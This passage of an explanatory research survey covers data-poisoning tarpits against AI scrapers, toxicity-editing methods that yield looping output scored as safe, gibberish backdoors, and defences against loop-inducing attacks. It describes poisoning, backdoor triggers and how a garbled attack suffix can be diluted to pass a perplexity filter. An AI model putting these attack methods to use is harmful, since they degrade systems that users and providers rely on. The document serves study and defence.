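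Nepenthes can also fill its pages with "Markov babble", according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025). A very simple model generates this text word by word, so it reads naturally in short stretches but makes no sense as a whole. Aaron hopes the babble will harm models trained on it.

Gergely Nagy's tool Iocaine originally put more emphasis on poisoning, but its current documentation, *iocaine 2.4.0*, presents it mainly as a way to reduce the load that crawlers put on a server. Nagy told Ars Technica that it immediately eliminated about 94% of the bot traffic to his site. Marcus Butler, who wrote a similar tool called Quixotic, expects such tools to give only "a very little protection" against copying and doesn't think they will destroy AI.

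Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, designed its own maze to avoid poisoning models. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that when Cloudflare detects a crawler ignoring a site's no-crawl instructions, it adds hidden links to AI-generated pages. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare doesn't want to spread misinformation. A model trained on them would therefore learn dull but accurate text. The pages waste the crawler's resources and help Cloudflare identify it, since hardly any human would follow four such links in a row.

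Crawlers collect junk on a huge scale. Dan Silvers built a website for a fictitious company, with a practically unlimited number of pages, and let crawlers read it freely. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) reports that the site answered a billion requests in five months. He counted about 248 million from the Chinese company Alibaba, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

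The OpenAI figure is interesting because Aaron had said in January 2025 that only OpenAI's crawler had escaped from Nepenthes. Silvers's site answers in about 10 milliseconds, so a crawler that leaves slow sites would not leave this one for being slow. But the counts only measure downloads, and companies may have discarded all the pages before training.

### What junk text does to a model

The best controlled evidence on general damage comes from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* They continued training four finished models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on real posts from the social network X, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions.

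The study defined junk in two ways. In the first, junk posts were short (fewer than 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes). The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. In the second, a language model sorted posts by content, labelling them junk if they had superficial topics, exaggerated claims or attention-seeking language. Its labels matched human judgements 76% of the time.

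The researchers also varied the share of junk for Llama 3 8B. In the table, "reasoning" is accuracy on school science questions when the model has to think step by step, and "long text" is a score for finding and combining information in a long document.

| Share of junk | Short, popular posts: reasoning | Short, popular posts: long text | Sensational posts: reasoning | Sensational posts: long text |
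|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

Short, popular posts did more damage as their share grew, but the damage was very small when they made up 20% of the data. With sensational posts, most of the damage disappeared when a fifth of the data was clean. Junk did not cause all of the decline, since the model trained only on long, unpopular posts also scored five points lower in reasoning than the original.

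After training on short, popular posts, the damaged model gave an answer without any reasoning in 84% of its failures on the science questions. Xing and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be brief from the posts. The model did not produce loops or nonsense, so a detector that looks for them would have missed the damage.

The damage was hard to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Even after the best repair they tried, the model scored 17.3 points below the original in reasoning, compared with 20 before the repair, and 9 points below on long text, compared with about 23. When the model criticised and corrected its own answers, it made more errors. Criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, brought the rate of skipped reasoning back to about its original level after six rounds.

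These results don't show that a campaign could do the same to a commercial model. The junk came to about 1.2 million tokens, but it was concentrated in a short extra round of training after the model was finished, which an outsider can't arrange. If a developer mixed the same tokens into a trillion others, they would make up about 0.0001% of the data, and the experiment didn't test any share between zero and 20%. The study is more worrying for developers who regularly update a model on fresh social media posts, where popular junk is plentiful without any campaign.

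### Why a decline would be hard to trace

Proving that poisoned pages made a model worse would require training it twice, with and without those pages, and comparing the results. Only the developer can do this for a commercial model. Outsiders can compare a new version with the last one, but the two differ in many ways, so other improvements could hide a small loss from poisoning. A visible decline could also have an innocent cause, as it did in February 2024.

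Campaigners could at least test whether their pages reach the training data. They could publish a made-up fact about a made-up word, wait for a new model, and ask it about the word with web search switched off. If the model repeated the made-up fact, that would show it had learned from the page, but not that the page had made its output worse.

Developers also try to remove such material. Ars Technica cites a May 2024 report by Laxmi Korada, a director at Microsoft, who found that all the leading AI companies had developed countermeasures against poisoning but still considered it a serious threat. A company that found damage might not announce it, so the lack of a public case doesn't prove that no attack has had an effect.

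### Poisoning as protest

Three academics at Monash University defend data poisoning as civil disobedience in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026). They compare it to sabotage in past labour disputes, in which hotel workers put salt in sugar bowls and farm workers broke machinery. They argue that breaking the rules to resist may be justified if governments allow AI companies to violate people's privacy, copyright or right to secure work. They accept that poisoning may be illegal. Computer misuse laws in the United States or Britain might apply, and poisoning would probably breach the companies' terms of service.

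They also raise a serious objection to their own argument. People tend to trust AI systems too much, so users may believe the bad answers that poisoning produces and suffer the harm the protesters wanted to prevent. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that the damage may fall on the wrong targets. Large AI companies filter their data, while the systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer checks.

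Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, gives the example of tricking Google's AI Overviews into saying that a cat in a top hat spoke Cantonese. He accepts that such tricks expose the limits of AI systems, but he finds it hard to see them as opposition to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made text. Jürgen Geuter, a technology critic who welcomed Nepenthes, told Ars Technica that companies can probably detect and discard the gibberish it generates. He values the tool as a political statement and as something to offer people who feel helpless.

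The objections apply much less to a trap on someone's own website than to a false news story. The trap mainly costs the crawler's owner money, and the website owner has often asked crawlers to stay away. A fake report of a death can mislead anyone who searches for it.

Traps use electricity, and this is the objection Aaron hears most often. He replies that AI companies will consume huge amounts of power whether or not he runs his trap, and that higher costs might slow investment. The evidence on whether traps reduce bot traffic is mixed. Nagy's trap drove most bots away from his site, but Silvers's endless website attracted many, and Alibaba's crawler alone overwhelmed the server.

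## Why can defences built for toxic content miss degraded output?

A defence that looks for toxic content can miss degraded output, such as a page of commas, because it contains nothing toxic. Some defences instead change the model itself through *model editing*, a small, targeted change to a trained model's weights meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest intact. Researchers have used it for *detoxification*, or stopping a model from producing toxic or otherwise unsafe content. These edits probably do little against attacks that cause loops or gibberish, and an edit that is too strong can itself cause loops. Standard safety tests may then count the damage as a success.

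### DINM: retraining part of one layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, introduced a method called DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), named after a technique for monitoring nerves during surgery. It needs only one harmful request, with an unsafe response and a safe one. The request includes an *attack prompt*, extra wording meant to get round the model's safety training. DINM works as follows:

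1. Run the model on the safe response and on the unsafe one, and record the residual stream after each layer.
2. Choose the layer where the two recordings are furthest apart.
3. Freeze all the model's weights except the second matrix of that layer's feed-forward network.
4. Adjust this matrix in ten training steps.

The training steps minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.1\,\log P'(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P'(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

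Here *P* and *P′* are the original and edited models' probabilities, *x* is the harmful request, $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe response and *q* is an ordinary question. The first term makes the safe response more likely. The second, a *KL divergence*, measures how far the edited model's probabilities on the ordinary question have moved from the original model's. DINM also ends every request with a short reminder telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable.

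Wang and colleagues tested edited models on variations of the request, such as a new question or a different attack prompt. The share of safe responses rose from 44% to 87% in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and from 47% to 97% in Mistral-7B. The reminder alone, without any change to the weights, produced about half of this improvement.

DINM edits the layer where the residual-stream vectors for a safe and an unsafe response differ most, but that gap can reflect differences other than toxicity. A refusal and a set of criminal instructions also differ in topic, tone and often length. Residual-stream vectors tend to grow in later layers too, so the largest gap may be there whatever the two texts are about. In Mistral-7B, DINM chose the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 test examples. The choice does matter, since editing a randomly chosen layer instead cut the average success rate from 97% to 68%. But this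 shows only that the last layer is a good place to change how the model responds, not that toxicity is stored there.

### ProFS: removing directions from the weights

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced, involves no training. It assumes that some directions in a model's internal vectors correspond to recognisable concepts. A few such directions together define a *subspace*, and ProFS tries to find and remove the one for toxicity:

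1. Collect pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. The main tests used 500 pairs.
2. Run the model on them, and at each layer subtract the vector for the non-toxic sentence from the vector for the toxic one.
3. Remove from these differences the direction of the average non-toxic vector, which mostly represents commas and other very common tokens. This step is called centring.
4. Find the few directions that account for most of what remains, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
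5. Remove those directions from the second feed-forward matrix in the middle and later layers.

If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the chosen directions and *W* is the original matrix, the edited matrix is:

$$W' = \left(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^{\top}\right) W$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). After the edit, the feed-forward networks in those layers can't add anything to the residual stream in the removed directions, although attention heads still can.

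Uppaal and colleagues interpreted each direction by looking up the vocabulary entries closest to it. In GPT-2, the two strongest directions mostly matched swear words and insults, and the next two matched general topics such as politics. The edit therefore removed only two directions.

The table shows their results for GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. The researchers scored the toxicity of the model's output with Detoxify, an automatic classifier, and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

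| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| DPO with 2,000 pairs | 36.4% | 29.9 |
| ProFS | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without centring | 9.9% | 94.9 |

Skipping the centring step gave by far the lowest toxicity score, but the edit also removed information about the most common words, and the model produced nonsense, including one short fragment repeated several times. Judged on toxicity alone, this version would have beaten all five other methods in the paper's comparison. Uppaal and colleagues noticed the damage because they also measured perplexity and read the output.

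### Why these edits may not help against loops and gibberish

The argument that toxicity edits miss degraded output has three premises:

- The methods need examples of unsafe content.
- They change how the model deals with that content.
- Researchers score the methods with safety classifiers, which can pass nonsense as safe.

These methods need unsafe examples because DINM compares an unsafe response with a safe one, and ProFS compares toxic sentences with harmless ones. A gibberish backdoor provides no such contrast. In the pre-training experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the response to the trigger in the poisoned documents was random Unicode characters, which are not toxic. A developer looking for unsafe responses to correct would have no reason to pick such a response.

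The edits may also change how the model deals with content that is not unsafe. DINM aims to replace unsafe answers with refusals, and ProFS aims to make toxic words less likely. Loop attacks do not require the model to write anything toxic. They can work, for example, by lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token or raising the probability of a short segment. But an edited matrix acts on every text the model processes, so a toxicity edit could accidentally weaken a loop attack or make loops more likely.

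The strongest evidence concerns safety classifiers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 1,800 responses that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The resulting classifier was about 97% accurate on test examples, but the labels didn't record whether a response was broken. In one of the paper's examples, an edited Mistral-7B keeps repeating the same sentence about breaking the law, and the response is marked as safe. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their editing method, DINM, often falls into repetition. They treated empty responses as neutral, because ignoring a user can be offensive, but had no similar category for repetitive ones.

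The classifier correctly labels a looping refusal as harmless, but it is a mistake to count every harmless response as a successful defence. By that standard, a model that produces nonsense after a single bit flip could score close to 100%.

### Pseudo-detoxification

In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026; not the team that developed Engorgio) use the term *pseudo-detoxification* for an apparent gain in safety that occurs because the edited model's output is degenerate. In their example, the model responds to a request for help with a crime with "Car. Car. Car. Car."

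They edited six models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Besides DINM they tested FT-M, which fine-tunes a model on safe responses without first looking for a toxic layer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each response was safe, and a separate detector looked for three signs of repetition:

- One token makes up most of the response.
- Repeated n-grams cover a large part of it.
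- It ends in a run of nearly identical tokens.

Dong and colleagues designed the detector to flag only extreme repetition, so that a normal answer with some redundancy would pass. It doesn't check for gibberish and could miss an answer that rambles without repeating itself, so the results may understate the damage.

The first test used DINM with 50 harmful requests from Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Unsafe responses almost disappeared, but most models became severely repetitive, and Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable degeneration.

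These edits used ten training steps and a *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the weights, of 0.0005. Dong and colleagues then tried five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, with 1 to 15 steps. Higher rates and more steps generally produced fewer unsafe responses and more repetition. At low rates, unsafe responses fell gradually while repetition rose, but the improvement levelled off before the models became much safer. FT-M showed a similar trade-off, and even Qwen2-7B degenerated under it, so that model's good result with DINM depends on the method as well as the model.

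This is good evidence that stronger edits cause repetition, because the researchers varied the strength directly, but it doesn't explain how. It may be that DINM teaches the model a single refusal by changing a matrix that acts at every token, and that this change keeps favouring the refusal's words after the refusal is complete. Self-reinforcement could then turn those words into a loop. That would fit the looping refusals that Wang and colleagues printed, but "Car. Car. Car. Car." looks more like general damage.

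### Several edits, and a better score

Developers usually want to correct more than one unsafe behaviour, so Dong and colleagues applied ten DINM edits one after another, each for a different harmful request. After each edit, they tested the model on all ten requests. If the edits worked well together, the number of bad responses would fall, or at least not rise, after each edit.

This happened only in Llama2-7B. Repetition increased sharply in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Ministral-8B didn't degenerate, but the edits seemed to interfere with each other and the model gave more unsafe responses. Qwen2-7B improved at first, then got worse after more than eight edits. The experiment used only one order of edits, and another order might give different results. But a developer can't rely on a method that works only when the edits happen to be in the right order.

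Dong and colleagues propose replacing the usual safety score with a count of failures, which includes both unsafe and repetitive responses. Suppose one edit leaves 10 unsafe and 2 repetitive responses out of 50, while a stronger edit leaves none unsafe and 45 repetitive. The stronger edit would get the better safety score, at 100% compared with 80%, despite having 45 failures compared with 12.

The count would still miss gibberish from a badly centred ProFS edit unless the text was also repetitive. It also gives repetition and harmful instructions equal weight, though a developer might reasonably prefer a useless answer to a dangerous one. Reporting separate numbers for repetition, harmful instructions and gibberish would let developers decide how much each matters.

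Two human annotators also checked some of the safety judgements, using Qwen2-7B's responses in English and Chinese, and agreed with Gemini at least 95% of the time. By their count, DINM reduced unsafe English responses from 88 out of 100 to 3, so the gain in safety was real in this model. But Dong and colleagues had chosen Qwen2-7B for this check because it degenerated least, so the high agreement is weak evidence of how Gemini judges nonsense.

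They also translated the requests into eight other languages, including Hindi, Thai and Spanish. Only Qwen2-7B with DINM worked consistently across these languages. For most of the other models, English edits didn't carry over well, which is another reason not to generalise from one good English result.

### Ordinary questions can suffer too

Dong and colleagues looked for repetition in answers to harmful requests, where a bad answer may not matter much to honest users. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also tested edited models on harmless requests. The table shows their results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. "Similarity" measures how close the edited models' answers to harmless requests were to the original model's, and the last column gives the score on a general knowledge test.

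| Method | Safe responses to new attacks | Similarity | Fluency | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | – | 7.89 | 64.8 |
| FT-L | 91% | 65 | 6.42 | 63.0 |
| WISE | 78% | 61 | 5.64 | 63.0 |
| DINM | 99% | 4 | 1.20 | 63.0 |
| ToxEdit | 99% | 95 | 8.07 | 62.7 |

FT-L, an earlier version of FT-M, and WISE are existing editing methods. ToxEdit is the method that Lu and colleagues propose.

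Fluency scores of this kind measure how varied the short word sequences in a text are. In the usual version, if $f_k$ is the share of all two-word sequences that are sequence *k*, the score for two-word sequences is:

$$-\sum_k f_k \log_2 f_k$$

The final score averages this with the same calculation for three-word sequences. An answer with 200 different sequences, each used once, would score about 7.6. A long run of "Car. Car. Car." would score 1 if each full stop counts as a word, because it contains only two different sequences of each length. DINM averaged 1.20 on harmless requests, so many of the answers must have been extremely repetitive.

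The knowledge score, however, fell by less than two points, probably because these questions can be answered in a few words, before the model starts to loop. A developer who ran only a safety test and a knowledge test would see nearly perfect safety and a small loss of ability, and would miss that the edited model is useless for most conversations.

Lu and colleagues also give examples in which models edited with FT-L or WISE repeat meaningless characters or sentences, and note that the safety test still classifies such output as safe. Their results and those of Dong and colleagues support each other. However, DINM's effect on LLaMA-3-8B may have been unusually bad, since it reduced fluency on Mistral-7B-Instruct only from 7.41 to 6.69.

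### Damage from editing facts

Researchers had already seen models lose general abilities after being edited to change facts. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four fact-editing methods to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. They then tested the edited models on eight unrelated tasks, including mathematics, summarising, dialogue and recognising names.

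A single edit with the KN method cut scores almost to zero on every task tested. Three of the tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The model had therefore probably stopped giving valid answers, as happens after some bit-flip attacks. The tests recorded only correct answers, so they don't show whether the model was looping or producing gibberish. With another method, ROME, performance tended to decline as the number of edits grew.

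Gu and colleagues blame *overfitting*, where the edit fits the new fact too closely and changes the weights more than necessary. One ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed 10% of the weights in the edited matrix by more than 17%, and 15 edits changed 52% of them by that much. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with DINM. When they asked edited models which city hosts the International Criminal Court, the models usually apologised and said they had no opinions.

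As a partial remedy, Gu and colleagues developed RECT, which cancels the changes in an edit that are small relative to the original weights. A change from 0.02 to 0.03 counts as 50%, while one from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as 2%, so RECT would keep the first before the second. Keeping the top 40% of changes preserved more than 94% of the edit's effect and much more of the model's general ability than keeping them all. Some tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, remained difficult, and the researchers didn't establish whether RECT works for larger numbers of edits. They tested it on factual edits, so it might not prevent the loops that toxicity edits cause.

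### Can careful tuning avoid the damage?

The damage that Dong and colleagues found after model editing is partly due to edits that were too strong. Their first test used a learning rate of 0.0005 for every model. Wang and colleagues had used that rate for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, but a rate 50 times lower, 0.00001, for Mistral-7B. The almost total collapse of Mistral-7B in the first test therefore exaggerates the damage a careful user should expect.

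But lower rates don't fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues give the lower rate for Mistral-7B, yet the looping refusals in their paper came from that model. Dong and colleagues chose the best settings for each model before making ten edits in a row, and several models still degenerated. On a new set of harmful requests, the tuned settings gave different results in English, sometimes much worse ones. Tuning also requires a measure of degeneration, because a developer who tunes for safety scores alone may choose the edit that does the most damage.

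ToxEdit is better evidence for the objection. It leaves the original matrix in place and edits a copy. A simple classifier uses the model's internal vector at the end of each request to judge whether the request is harmful. Requests it classifies as harmful go through the edited copy, and all others go through the original. In LLaMA-3-8B, this kept fluency on harmless requests at 8.07, slightly above the unedited model's 7.89. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent every request through the edited copy, fluency fell to 2.47 and similarity to 7. The edit was still damaging, but the classifier kept ordinary requests away from it. Lu and colleagues say ToxEdit still sometimes repeats sentences.

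Toxicity editing doesn't have to make a model useless, but that doesn't mean it protects the model against loops and gibberish. ToxEdit may be especially unlikely to do so because its classifier learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. An ordinary question with a backdoor trigger or a loop-causing suffix contains no harmful request, so the classifier would probably send it through the original matrix, and the attack would work exactly as it did before the edit.

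### Could an edit target repetition instead?

Another objection is that repetition may be localised enough to edit directly. Hiraoka and Inui's experiments offer some support, since switching off a small number of "repetition neurons" made loops less common. Yona and colleagues report that their patch for repeated tokens leaves the model's overall performance intact, but the patch is meant to prevent drift into unrelated text, not loops.

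ProFS might also work with different examples. It finds whatever most consistently distinguishes two sets of text, regardless of which set is labelled as bad. Uppaal and colleagues found that swapping the labels in half of the pairs made almost no difference. A developer could therefore replace the toxic sentences with looping text and the harmless ones with normal text. The main risk is that models may produce loops using the same directions they need for copying names, code and quotations. Removing those directions could do the same kind of damage as removing the direction for common words.

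For backdoors, an edit can target the trigger instead of the response. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an automatic edit that removes the direction of a suspected trigger token from a model's early layers. Across 17 backdoored models, the edit reduced the attack's average success rate from 100% to 14% and raised perplexity by only 1%. In 14 of the models, the success rate fell below 10%, while accuracy and perplexity stayed close to their original values. The average suggests that the backdoor survived almost intact in two or all three of the others.

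Such an edit could in principle work against any triggered response, including gibberish, because it doesn't need examples of the response. But it isn't very specific, since removing the direction of a random token also cut the attack's success rate, to 65%. Removing the directions of the three most suspicious tokens worked less well than removing one, and reduced accuracy on clean inputs from 87% to 61%.

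These results are a good reason to develop edits for degenerate output, as an alternative to the activation methods in the next section. They don't show that existing toxicity edits help. If anything, they suggest that an edit has to target the loop, the gibberish or the trigger to work reliably.

### A direct test

The claim that toxicity edits miss loops and gibberish attacks is an inference from how the edits work. Wang, Uppaal, Lu, Dong and their colleagues tested edited models on harmful requests and ordinary tasks, but not against prompts designed to cause loops or gibberish backdoors. A limited search found no study that tests a toxicity edit against a gibberish backdoor.

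In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could plant a gibberish backdoor in a model, apply DINM or ProFS with the usual toxic examples, and compare how often the trigger causes gibberish before and after. They should also apply an unrelated edit of the same size to another copy of the backdoored model. Since removing a random token's direction weakened some backdoors, a small improvement after a toxicity edit might have nothing to do with toxicity.

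A gradient search fits a loop prompt to a model's exact weights, so almost any edit to the model might stop an old prompt from working. Researchers would also have to repeat the search on the edited model to find out whether the attack had become harder or the attacker just needed a new prompt.

They would also need to count refusals, because an edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything could reduce the rates of loops and gibberish to zero without giving users useful answers.

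## What detects and stops loops and nonsense while a model is running?

Providers can screen a request before the model reads it, control how the software picks tokens, or monitor and alter the model's internal activity. Forbidding repeated phrases is the most reliable way to stop loops, but it also blocks repetition that users want. Most of these methods look for repetition or excessive length, so they would miss a short burst of gibberish.

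### Screening the request

A perplexity filter measures how predictable each incoming prompt is and rejects those above a threshold. It suits prompts from a gradient search, because the search chooses tokens for their effect on the model and not for how natural they look. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, report these perplexities:

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
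|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| GCG | 5,104 | 843 | 17,212 |
| P-DoS | 249 | 287 | 197 |
| AutoDoS | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

GCG uses gradients to search over prompt tokens. P-DoS requests trigger endless repetition in a model fine-tuned on poisoned data. AutoDoS, from the Crabs paper, uses plain-language prompts that call for a very long answer.

With a threshold of 50, the filter would reject typical GCG and P-DoS prompts but accept AutoDoS prompts, which are even more predictable than ordinary ones. Adding a minimum score of 5 would catch AutoDoS, but it would probably also reject standard contracts, forms and much computer code. Attackers could get round the minimum by adding a few sentences that are harder to predict.

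Attackers can also hide a garbled suffix in a long prompt. If 30 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 follow 300 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 12, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 21. Checking short stretches of the prompt separately prevents this, as it does for outputs.

Another option is to ask a language model whether a prompt looks like an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this method caught every AutoDoS and GCG prompt on all three models but none of the P-DoS requests. This is probably because P-DoS relies on a fault in the model, and a request to repeat something looks innocent. Most results in the comparison are round figures such as 20% or 80%, so it probably used few test prompts.

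No text filter can help when the attack is in an image, as with RECITE, or in the model's weights.

### Length limits and repetition penalties

The simplest control is a length limit. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the length of answers in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A limit of 2,000 tokens would have cut off less than 0.3% of those answers, while a limit of 400 would have cut off about 22%. Reasoning models need much higher limits. A limit also doesn't change the text before the cut, so the length cap described in the first section saved computation but left nearly all the loops in place.

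A *repetition penalty* makes tokens less likely if the model has already used them. Before the software turns the model's scores into probabilities, it adjusts them, for instance like this:

$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha c_v$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token *v*, $c_v$ is the number of times it has occurred and α is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.98 and the best alternative, which is new to the text, has 0.01. Their scores differ by about 4.6. With α = 0.1, the looping token has to occur 46 times before the two are equally likely, and self-reinforcement may widen the gap as the loop repeats.

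A stronger penalty would break the loop sooner, but it would also damage long normal answers. The word "the" might occur 50 times in 1,000 words of ordinary prose. With α = 0.5, its score would be 25 lower, and the model could hardly use it.

Other versions subtract a fixed amount no matter how often a token has occurred. This penalises common words less but can barely affect a loop. Subtracting 1 from the looping token's score in the example would lower its probability only from 0.98 to about 0.95. Yu and colleagues found that loops were still fairly easy to cause with the models' default penalties switched on, but they don't give the strength of those penalties, and defaults are often weak or zero.

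In 2019, Sean Welleck and colleagues built a penalty of this kind into training. Their method, *unlikelihood training*, adds −log(1 − *p*) to the loss for each token that has already occurred, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. A used token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.1.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' survey cites later research suggesting that such penalties may not fully correct the model's skewed probabilities. The survey also describes training methods that discourage copying more directly. HAPAX excludes from the training loss any token that an induction head could have predicted. Repetition Dropout randomly stops the model from attending to repeated words.

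### Blocking repeated phrases

*No-repeat n-gram blocking* is stricter than a penalty. Before each step, the software finds every token that would complete an n-gram already in the text and sets its probability to zero. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested it on three image-reading models with up to three attacks each. With blocking, the loop rate was 0% to 4% in all eight combinations of model and attack.

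The rule can't tell a loop from a table. Suppose *n* is 3, each word or punctuation mark is one token, and a model is listing a library's opening hours:

1. The model writes "Monday: nine to five. Tuesday: nine". The next word should be "to", but ": nine to" already appears in Monday's entry, so the software blocks it.
2. The model writes "until" instead, which does no harm.
3. On Wednesday, the software blocks both "to" and "until" after ": nine". The model might now write "nine thirty to five", which is fluent and wrong.

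Computer code is even less flexible. Many Python programs contain several loops that begin "for i in range(n)". When the model starts the second one, the software blocks "in" after "for i". The model can write "for j in range" instead, but "in range(" has also occurred before, so the software blocks the opening bracket and the program won't run.

A larger *n* blocks less legitimate text but misses more loops. With *n* = 10, the software would allow both examples unless longer passages recurred. It would also miss a loop with a counter, such as the "Item 41 is ready" example in the first section. It would still block a song's chorus or a standard legal notice that has to appear twice.

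### Recognising a loop from the model's activity

RecurrentDetector, which Yu and colleagues developed, looks for repetition in the model's internal activity, so the repeated text doesn't have to be identical. It works as follows:

1. Wait until the model has written 400 tokens.
2. For each token, record which neurons in the feed-forward networks are active, as a list of ones and zeros.
3. Compare the lists for different tokens, and measure similarity as the share of entries that match.
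4. Find each token's highest similarity to any other token.
5. Give these values to a small trained classifier, both in their original order and sorted by size. If it recognises a loop, stop the answer. Otherwise, repeat the check after the next token.

In loops, the highest similarity typically rose above 0.95, compared with about 0.85 in normal text. Measuring similarity helps detect loops that change slightly each time, as in one test where a model kept repeating its instructions for creating a database table and changed only the table's name.

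Yu and colleagues tested the detector on six open models. The normal examples were ShareGPT prompts and failed attacks. The loops came from an automated search that recombined and altered short strings of random tokens.

| Model | Loops caught | False alarms on normal answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.0% | 2.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.0% | 0% | 95.2% |
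| Gemma-2-2B | 91.6% | 5.2% | 93.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 97.1% | 3.8% | 96.6% |
| Average | 82.9% | 2.6% | 95.2% |

The average accuracy of 95% overstates how dependable the detector is. On Llama-2-13B, it reached that accuracy while missing half the loops. Judging from these figures, only about 10% of the test examples for this model were loops, so a detector that never flagged a loop would have scored about 90%.

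Loops are probably much rarer in practice, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a service produces a million answers, of which 1,000 are loops and 220,000 are long enough to check. At the average rates, the detector would stop about 830 loops and 5,700 good answers. A provider could reduce the harm by running a second check after each alarm, such as a search for repeated text, before cutting off the answer.

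Each check took 0.36 milliseconds on average. Yu and colleagues compare this with the 14 to 25 milliseconds that GPT-4o took per token, so the delay would be roughly 1% to 3%. It's unclear whether the 0.36 milliseconds includes recording and comparing the neurons' activity.

The provider can read this activity, but a developer who rents a model through an API usually can't. The normal examples also don't include a deliberate test of legitimate repetition. Someone who asks for the same five facts about each of 100 towns wants a repetitive answer, and the model's activity while writing it might look much like its activity during a loop.

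### Protecting other users

PD3F is designed to keep long answers from delaying other users' requests. It combines a scheduler, which decides whose request the server processes next, with a rule that makes the model more likely to stop.

After each request, the software calculates two numbers. The consumption index compares the request with the average normal one:

$$I_c = \frac{\sqrt{T^2 + G^2 + L_{\text{out}}^2}}{\sqrt{\bar{T}^2 + \bar{G}^2 + \bar{L}_{\text{out}}^2}}$$

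*T* is the running time, *G* is the peak use of the graphics processor and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the number of output tokens. The barred letters are averages for normal requests. Suppose a normal request takes 10 seconds, uses 90% of the processor and produces 300 tokens, while an attack takes 130 seconds, uses 95% and produces 4,096 tokens. The attack's index is then about 13. If the formula uses these units, nearly all of the index comes from output length, since 4,096 is about 14 times 300.

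The other number, the tendency index, measures whether the request has a similar profile to normal ones in running time, memory use, input length and output length. A request that is normal on both indexes raises the user's reputation score, and one that is abnormal on both lowers it sharply. The server gives priority to users with high scores. Users who have waited a long time regain some of their score, so one bad request doesn't shut them out permanently.

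The score also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's next answer:

$$L_u = L_{\min} + \frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

$S_u$ is the user's score, $S_0$ is the score given to new users, $L_{\max}$ is the system's length limit and $L_{\min}$ is twice the average length of a normal answer. If normal answers average 300 tokens and the system's limit is 4,096, a user whose score has halved gets 2,348 tokens. Once an answer passes the user's limit, the software raises the score of the end-of-sequence token, and raises it further if one token keeps recurring. The model usually stops soon afterwards.

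Zhang and colleagues simulated ten normal users with five requests each, alongside attackers. During AutoDoS attacks, PD3F increased the number of normal requests completed per minute by up to about 500% compared with serving requests in order of arrival. On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing its scheduler with a round-robin one cut the rate from 1.7 normal requests per minute to 0.8, and removing its stopping rule increased the total time from 5,468 seconds to 12,776.

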